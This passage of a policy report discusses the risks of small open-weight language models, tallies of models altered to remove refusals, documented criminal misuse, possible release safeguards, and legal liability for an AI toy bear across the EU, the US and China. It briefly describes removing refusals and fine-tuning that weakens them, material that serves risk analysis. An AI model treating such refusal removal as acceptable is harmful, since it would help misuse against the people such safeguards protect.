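These are counts of published pages, so the number of distinct models is smaller. A language model did the labelling, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different search method and found 11,598 altered models. Both studies found thousands, so anyone who wants a small model without refusals can already find one. This supports the third view, because one more small model with weak refusals makes little difference to that person.

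### Documented misuse

The use of altered models is harder to track, because a model that runs locally sends no record to anyone. 10a Labs searched public software on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an altered model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the most common type.

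Publishing a malicious program doesn't prove that anyone used it successfully. 10a Labs also doesn't say how many of the malicious programs used small models. The two hacking tools it describes in detail both run on a version of Mixtral, which is far larger than 8 billion parameters. But the most popular sexual roleplay application in its data uses a 7-billion-parameter model, so small models are evidently good enough to meet some of this demand.

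Criminals have also used hosted models. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, identified four uncensored models behind them. Two were downloadable, and the other two were older OpenAI models available only through the company's servers. 10a Labs describes a company that now sells access to uncensored models on its own servers, so a user who wants no refusals may not need to run a model locally.

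For fraud, a larger hosted model would usually write at least as well as a small local one. The local model's advantage is secrecy, since no provider can detect the fraud and close the account. But a larger open-weight model running on a laptop provides the same secrecy and writes better. A small model therefore helps criminals most when they need secrecy and have only weak hardware, and these figures don't measure how many are in that position.

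The strongest evidence of harm from open weights concerns image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A hosted service could have blocked such requests and reported the people who made them, so the ability to run and alter the models freely probably contributed to the harm. This is a good reason to take the first view seriously for image generators, but a weaker one for small language models, which have no comparable record of harm.

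### What each measure can reach

Measures to reduce misuse can apply before a model is published, to the websites that distribute it, or to the products that contain it. Few of them affect copies that people already have.

| Measure | Effect on future copies | Effect on a model already on a device |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can delay or prevent publication | None |
| Staged release | Reveals problems while the maker can still withdraw access | None |
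| Licence or use policy | Deters companies that could be sued | Can deter the same companies, if the licence restricts uses |
| Moderation by model hubs | Makes harmful versions harder to find | None |
| Model card with obedience results | Helps developers choose a model | May prompt a manufacturer to replace it |
| Signed updates | None | Can replace it, if the device receives and installs the update |

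In a staged release, a maker first offers a model through its own servers, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only if nothing serious appears. Casper and colleagues recommend this so that the maker can change the safeguards or the release plan before the weights are public. It costs a large company little, but a university group that can't afford servers might have to rely on a few invited testers. The early stage can't show what people will do once they can alter the weights, so the maker should also test an altered copy.

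**Licences and use policies.** Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict what people use the model for, and its copyright permission is irrevocable. Earlier Gemma models came with Google's list of prohibited uses. Alibaba also published its small Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, while Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 includes an acceptable use policy. A toy company might obey such a policy because Meta could sue it, but an anonymous scammer has no reason to, and Meta would struggle even to learn that he was using its model.

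Websites such as Hugging Face can label or remove altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models as unsuitable for all audiences. Removal might do more, since three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. But the second-largest of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site, and 10a Labs reports that other copies of its models are still in circulation. Moderation can make altered models harder to find, which may deter casual users but not determined ones.

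A model card, the document that describes a model to people who might use it, could report how often the model follows a developer's rule when a user asks for the opposite. A toy company choosing between Gemma-4-E2B and Gemma-4-E4B would then know that putting a rule in the system prompt gives it more authority only in the larger model. The results need to come from the compressed version that the product will use. Artificial Analysis already tests phone models this way, and found that the best instruction follower on the iPhone scored 59% on a test of precise rules about output. That test doesn't cover conflicts between the developer and the user, so a model card would need to add them.

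A manufacturer can digitally sign each model file and have the device refuse to load any file without a valid signature. This stops anyone from slipping an altered model into an update and gives the manufacturer a safe way to replace a faulty one. But the toy bear has no internet connection, so a parent has to connect it to a computer to update it. An owner who opens the toy may be able to remove the check, and can also run a copy of the model on a laptop, where the signature has no effect.

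Of the safeguards discussed earlier, only those built into the weights stay with every copy of the model. The effects of filtering the training data have proved harder to undo than refusals learned in training.

Rules in one country would also leave many models available from others. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 942 million downloads by March 2026. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective. Governments might agree on that for a few very capable models, but small models are much cheaper to train, so many more organisations would have to comply.

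### Findings that would change the answer

An experiment that measures marginal risk directly would provide the most useful evidence. Researchers could give volunteers harmless tasks that require the same skills as fraud or a cyberattack. One group would use search engines and existing open-weight models, and the other would also have the new small model with its refusals removed. If 10% of the first group succeeded, researchers would need about 680 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, and a trial with 50 people in each group could easily miss it.

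A clear rise would be strong evidence against the third view, because it would mean the new model offers something the alternatives don't. If repeated trials found no rise, even with newer small models, supporters of testing would have little reason to extend it to models of this size. Amodei says testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk, so he would presumably accept either result.

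The companies that signed the open letter asked for evidence of actual harm, and criminal investigations could provide that evidence. The most persuasive cases would be those where police found a small model on an offender's computer and learned that hosted services had already refused to help. A few such cases would show that developer safeguards had failed, and many would justify conditions on release. If investigators kept finding that offenders had used hosted models or much larger open ones instead, restricting small models would prevent little harm.

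On present evidence, the third view is the most convincing for language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Small models without refusals are already widespread, larger ones can be used just as secretly, and the documented cases of serious harm mostly involve other kinds of model. Makers should still test an altered copy before publishing a new model, because this takes few resources at small sizes and they can't undo a release. This judgement would change if small models became good at long tasks or could store far more technical knowledge.

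Restricting the release of small open-weight models would do little to protect a child who asks a toy bear for a pirate story, because a model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still be unsuitable for a toy.

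## Who is legally responsible for a small model in a product

If the toy bear tells a child to do something dangerous, at least four businesses could share legal responsibility. One trained the 1-billion-parameter model and published its weights, and another fine-tuned it on gentle stories. A toy company wrote the system prompt and built the bear, and a shop sold it. The law treats the four differently, and several of the rules that matter most to the toy company take effect in the next three months.

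### What the EU requires of the model's developer

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products built on them. The model rules cover "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

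The Act doesn't define how large a general-purpose model has to be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test: a model that generates language normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The European Commission still gave that figure on its website in May 2026. For most language models, a developer can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

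training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. The token counts below come from Google's model card for Gemma 3 and Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the 10²³ threshold |
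|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.27 billion | 6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 10% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | 12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 130% |

Qwen3-0.6B is smaller than Gemma 3 1B but falls on the stricter side of the threshold, because Alibaba trained it on 18 times as much text. Similarly, in the Commission's own examples, an unnamed model with 600 million parameters is over the threshold, while one with 3.8 billion is under it, at 7.5 × 10²² floating-point operations of training.

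Distillation makes the threshold an even poorer guide to what a model can do. For models of this size, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's own weights. This excludes the computation used to train a teacher model and, it seems, to generate synthetic data. For the most advanced models, the Commission counts the generation of synthetic data that isn't public, but not the teacher's training. A company can therefore stay under the threshold by distilling a small model from a large one, while a competitor that reaches the same ability by training on more raw text goes over it.

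A model under the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, and one over the threshold may not count if it can only do a narrow task. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025, including Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3-0.6B, into compliance.

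Developers of open-source models have fewer duties. If the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model for free, the developer doesn't have to write documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Qwen3-0.6B has such a licence. Gemma 3 probably doesn't qualify, because Google's terms prohibit certain uses.

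Google probably has no duty to document the limits of Gemma 3 1B because the model is under the threshold, and Alibaba has none for Qwen3-0.6B because of its licence. The bear's manufacturer therefore can't count on the AI Act to make either developer reveal how poorly its model follows system prompts.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model developer

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Gemma 3 1B, that would mean training on about 670 billion tokens. If the company that fine-tunes the bear's model uses 20,000 stories of 300 tokens each and goes through them three times, it trains on 18 million tokens, about 1/37,000 of the limit.

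The Commission set the computation limit high so that ordinary adaptations would not create new duties. But computation is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. Budathoki and colleagues found that even a small adapter trained on harmless examples can weaken refusals. Even above the limit, the company would only have to document its own changes.

The toy company is responsible for the bear as an AI system, regardless of who made the model. It can also become responsible for the model itself if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company sells the bear there anyway.

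### The bear under EU product rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that under the Commission's guidelines, a notice in the manual is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders. A talking toy bear would therefore probably have to tell the child itself that it is an AI. A recorded sentence would do this every time, whereas a 1-billion-parameter model might ignore a system prompt instruction to do it.

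Companies must also mark synthetic text and audio so that software can recognise it. This requirement could apply to the bear's voice. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), products on sale before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.

The AI Act's heaviest duties, such as risk management and technical documentation for the whole product, apply to "high-risk" systems. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products that already have EU safety rules, including toys.

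The bear might not be high-risk. Under the European Union's new toy safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), an AI toy is high-risk if the AI is a safety component and the toy needs an outside assessment. Under the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which is not the purpose of a model that tells stories.

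A classifier that checks the bear's stories arguably serves a safety function. If so, a manufacturer that adds one could face heavier duties than one that relies on a system prompt alone, which would discourage the safer design. The Commission's draft guidelines may reduce the difference. Paul, Weiss reports that they would also cover AI whose failure would endanger someone in practice, whatever its maker intended. That could include a story model that suggests climbing out of a window. The guidelines aren't final, and courts haven't ruled on the question because the duties haven't started.

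The toy safety law applies to toys placed on the market from 1 August 2030, according to Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 published*. Until then, a 2009 directive applies. Under the new law, manufacturers are to consider mental health risks from "digitally connected" toys, but it isn't clear that this covers a bear with no internet connection. The law leaves AI hazards mostly to the AI Act, which may not treat the bear as high-risk. The toy law's general requirement that toys be safe still covers hazards that have no specific rule.

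The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity rules for products that people can be expected to connect to another device or a network, so it probably covers the bear if parents update it by cable. The manufacturer would then have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Under the version adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited security flaws since 11 September 2026, and their other duties start on 11 December 2027. Talking toys that connect to the internet face stricter checks, which don't apply to the offline bear.

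The older brother's tricks probably would not count as exploiting a security flaw, because he changes what the bear says without breaking into anything. An unsigned update that let a stranger replace the model would be a much clearer example of a security flaw.

### If the bear injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, and therefore AI models.

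An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider foreseeable use and the needs of the people the product is for, so a reply that is acceptable from a general chatbot could make a children's toy defective. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, but a child who is only frightened by a story about a stabbing would probably have no claim.

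Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a product leaves their control. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software they still control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If the manufacturer of a toy bear publishes an update and a parent never installs it, the manufacturer isn't liable for the missing update. But if the bear already tended to describe stabbings when it was sold, the defect was there from the start, and publishing a fix later probably wouldn't protect the manufacturer from claims over bears that nobody updated.

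Proving what the bear said could be difficult because nobody else has a record of the conversation, and the same question may get a different reply next time. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A log stored inside the bear would give both sides better evidence, but it would somewhat reduce the child's privacy.

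The maker of a defective component, which could include the model's developer, can also be liable. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether that exclusion covers a model that a large technology company gives away, and they have not yet had a case under the directive. The toy company can't use the exclusion, because it sells the bear. If it is based outside the EU, the importer is liable too, and a shop can become liable if it fails to identify its supplier within a month of being asked.

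| Business | Main responsibilities in the EU |
|---|---|
| Model's developer | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary if the model is general-purpose, with less for open-source models. Possible liability for a defective component |
| Fine-tuner | Documentation of its changes, only above the one-third limit. Possible liability for a defective component |
| Toy company | AI disclosure, toy safety, cybersecurity and liability for a defective bear. High-risk duties from August 2028 if they apply |
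| Shop | Liability if it can't identify the manufacturer, importer or supplier |

### Two American states ban the toy

On September 10, California approved a ban on toys that contain a "companion chatbot." The law, published in full in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits anyone from making or selling such toys until January 1, 2031. It gives no start date, so under the state's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers toys for children under 16, whether the model runs on a server or inside the toy.

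Under the law, a companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions". A toy bear that remembers the child's name and asks about yesterday's game would almost certainly qualify, but one that forgets everything when it is switched off might not, though the law doesn't define "interaction".

New York has banned AI chatbot toys for children for five years. Dent's *New York state bans AI chatbot toys for kids* (2026) reported in late November that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the ban. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), it starts 90 days after becoming law, which would be in late February. TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a description of the banned toys as ones that "use the internet", but the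 Senate bill contains no such condition, so the manufacturer shouldn't assume that an offline toy is exempt.

The New York definition is also narrower than California's because it requires a system to have three features together. According to the New York State Senate, an AI companion remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life. A manufacturer could therefore try to stay outside the ban by removing one of these features. Removing the memory is the most dependable choice, because ordinary software can guarantee that earlier conversations are not carried over. Telling the model in the system prompt never to ask about feelings would be much riskier, because the model might ask anyway.

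California's definition poses a similar problem for makers of video games. It excludes a game character limited to replies about the game, but only if the character "cannot" discuss subjects such as self-harm or keep up a conversation about anything else. A small model with a system prompt to talk only about the game would probably not meet that condition, because such models often answered off-topic questions in Lei and colleagues' tests. A character limited to a fixed list of replies would meet it easily.

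| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | For children under 16 | For children of 12 or younger, under a federal definition |
| Who can sue | People injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| What they can seek | Damages and a court order | Up to $15,000 a day per violation and a court order |
| Must someone be injured? | Yes | No |

Both states ban selling these toys as well as making them, so a shop could be liable too. In New York, however, the attorney general can act only against an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides the AI companion in a toy. It isn't clear whether a shop "provides" one. Neither ban is aimed at a developer that only publishes a model. Neither ban is in force yet, so no court could have settled these questions.

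Supporters of the ban say lawmakers need time to set safety standards. In a statement released by Senator Steve Padilla's office, the president of the advocacy group Children Now said that AI toys without guardrails could seriously harm young children. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the ban is too broad and would deny children useful technology.

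The objection has some force, because both definitions depend on companionship rather than on what the toy says. In New York, a bear that describes a stabbing would be legal if it doesn't remember the child, while a bear that speaks only sentences a person has checked could be illegal if it remembers her and asks how she feels about her new school. But emotional dependence is also a real concern, and checking each sentence doesn't address it.

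### Other American rules

New York law requires operators of companion apps to have a way to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and to then refer the user to a crisis service (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). California's 2025 law on companion chatbots has similar requirements and, from July 2027, also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. An app that runs on a phone and never contacts a server would need some way to count them, perhaps by asking users to share an anonymous total. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, injured users can sue in California, while in New York only the attorney general can seek penalties.

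California and New York both added further rules for children this autumn. California's include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's governor signed a child safety law for AI chatbots in October (Holt, 2026, *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*).

Consumer protection law applies to what a company promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and in 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. A toy company that advertises the bear as "child-safe" would similarly need evidence, and a well-written system prompt isn't enough because the bear may not follow it.

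A toy company can also be responsible for a part that someone else supplied. In another 2025 case, the FTC accused the robot maker Apitor of letting a third party's software collect children's locations without their parents' consent. Apitor settled. The case concerned privacy, so it doesn't establish who is responsible for a model's replies.

The closest case about a chatbot's replies involved Character.AI, a hosted service. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims over her son's death, including a claim against Google as a component maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot was defective. The claim against Google depended on allegations that it had helped build the service. A developer that publishes a model and has no contact with the toy company is less involved in the product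 than Google allegedly was.

Laws on frontier models are very unlikely to apply to the bear. SB 53, signed in 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 8,000 times as many as the formula above gives for Gemma 3 1B. The frontier bills before Congress also target the most advanced models. A federal bill on AI toys would matter more to this manufacturer, and Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a member of Congress has introduced one.

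### China's rules

Chinese law puts most of the responsibility on whoever offers the product to the public. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, the provider of a public generative AI service is responsible for the content as its producer, and must take steps to stop children from becoming dependent on the service. The rules contain no express exemption for models that run offline, but regulators wrote them with online services in mind. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI that imitates human personalities. They would require a guardian's consent before such a service could offer a child emotional companionship.

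If a defective toy injures someone, the Civil Code allows them to claim against either the manufacturer or the seller. That is simpler for a family than the EU's system, where claiming against the seller is usually a last resort.

In a case reported in January 2026, a user sued in the Hangzhou Internet Court over false information from a chatbot. The court treated the chatbot as a service instead of a product, so the user had to prove fault, and he lost. A talking bear is a physical product, so a court might well treat it differently.

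### Whether duties should fall on the model or the product

The main argument for putting more duties on developers is that a developer could fix a model's weakness once for every product that uses the model, or at least measure it and publish the result. Small toy companies can't easily train a model to follow system prompts reliably, and many won't discover its weaknesses if each company has to do so for itself.

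A developer doesn't know which products its model will be used in. A description of a stabbing may be fine in an app for crime writers and unacceptable in a toy bear for five-year-olds, so no single version of the model can suit both. The company that makes the bear decides who it is for and which replies it can give, and only that company can test the finished toy.

The developer of a hosted model has more control over how it is used than the developer of a model that runs on the device. In 2025, the consumer group U.S. PIRG found that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that used an OpenAI model, discussed sexual subjects and explained where to find knives. OpenAI suspended the toy's maker from using its models. A developer whose model runs offline inside the toy cannot cut off access this way, so it makes little sense to expect the same supervision from that developer.

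The more convincing division makes the toy company responsible for safe behaviour and gives the developer a modest duty to provide information. EU law comes fairly close to this, but its duty to inform does not cover the models in this example. Requiring developers to publish how often a model follows its system prompt would help fill the gap. Developers can automate the test for this, so even small ones could afford it.

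### Whether relying on a system prompt is reasonable care

In an American negligence case, a family would argue that the toy company failed to take reasonable care. No court seems to have published a ruling on whether a company can rely on a system prompt that a small model is known to follow poorly, but older cases suggest how a court might approach the question.

In 1947, Judge Learned Hand described carelessness as a comparison of costs. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

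cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose the company sells 100,000 bears with only a system prompt. Each gives 100 replies a day, and 2% are unsafe, as assumed earlier, which comes to 73 million unsafe replies a year. If one in 10 million of these leads to an injury that costs $50,000, the expected harm is $365,000 a year. A classifier that catches 85% of unsafe replies would prevent about $310,000 of that harm. If adding the classifier costs $200,000, the company should have added it.

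If only one unsafe reply in 100 million leads to an injury, the classifier prevents just $31,000 of harm a year, and leaving it out looks reasonable. Nobody has measured this rate for talking toys. Courts also rarely apply the formula so literally, and jurors may give harm to children more weight than its dollar value. Testing still matters, because a company that never measured how often its bear gives unsafe replies can't show that it weighed the risk.

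The company could reply that everyone in the industry uses system prompts. Hand rejected a similar defence in a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs had no radio to receive weather warnings, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap precaution. For the bear, a small encoder or a fixed list of replies might be a comparable precaution.

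The company would also struggle to claim that it didn't know about the problem. Researchers have published the failure rates of several small models, and Google DeepMind's documentation recommends extra safeguards. If someone claimed that the bear's design was defective, many American courts would ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bear with restricted replies is an obvious candidate, though the company could argue that it is a different and less appealing toy.

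The EU's best guide to adequate safeguards is in the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, unless their makers have taken adequate precautions. Examples of these precautions include "safe prompt design", refusal training and content filters. The precautions are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification".

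That ban does not cover pirate stories, but courts could find its standard useful in other cases. Under that standard, the bear's manufacturer would be responsible for what the older brother gets the toy to say, because he only talks to it, but probably not for what it says after an owner opens it and replaces the model. A system prompt could be part of an adequate design if tests on the finished bear showed that it worked. With a 1-billion-parameter model and a rule as vague as "avoid violence", a prompt alone would probably fail those tests.
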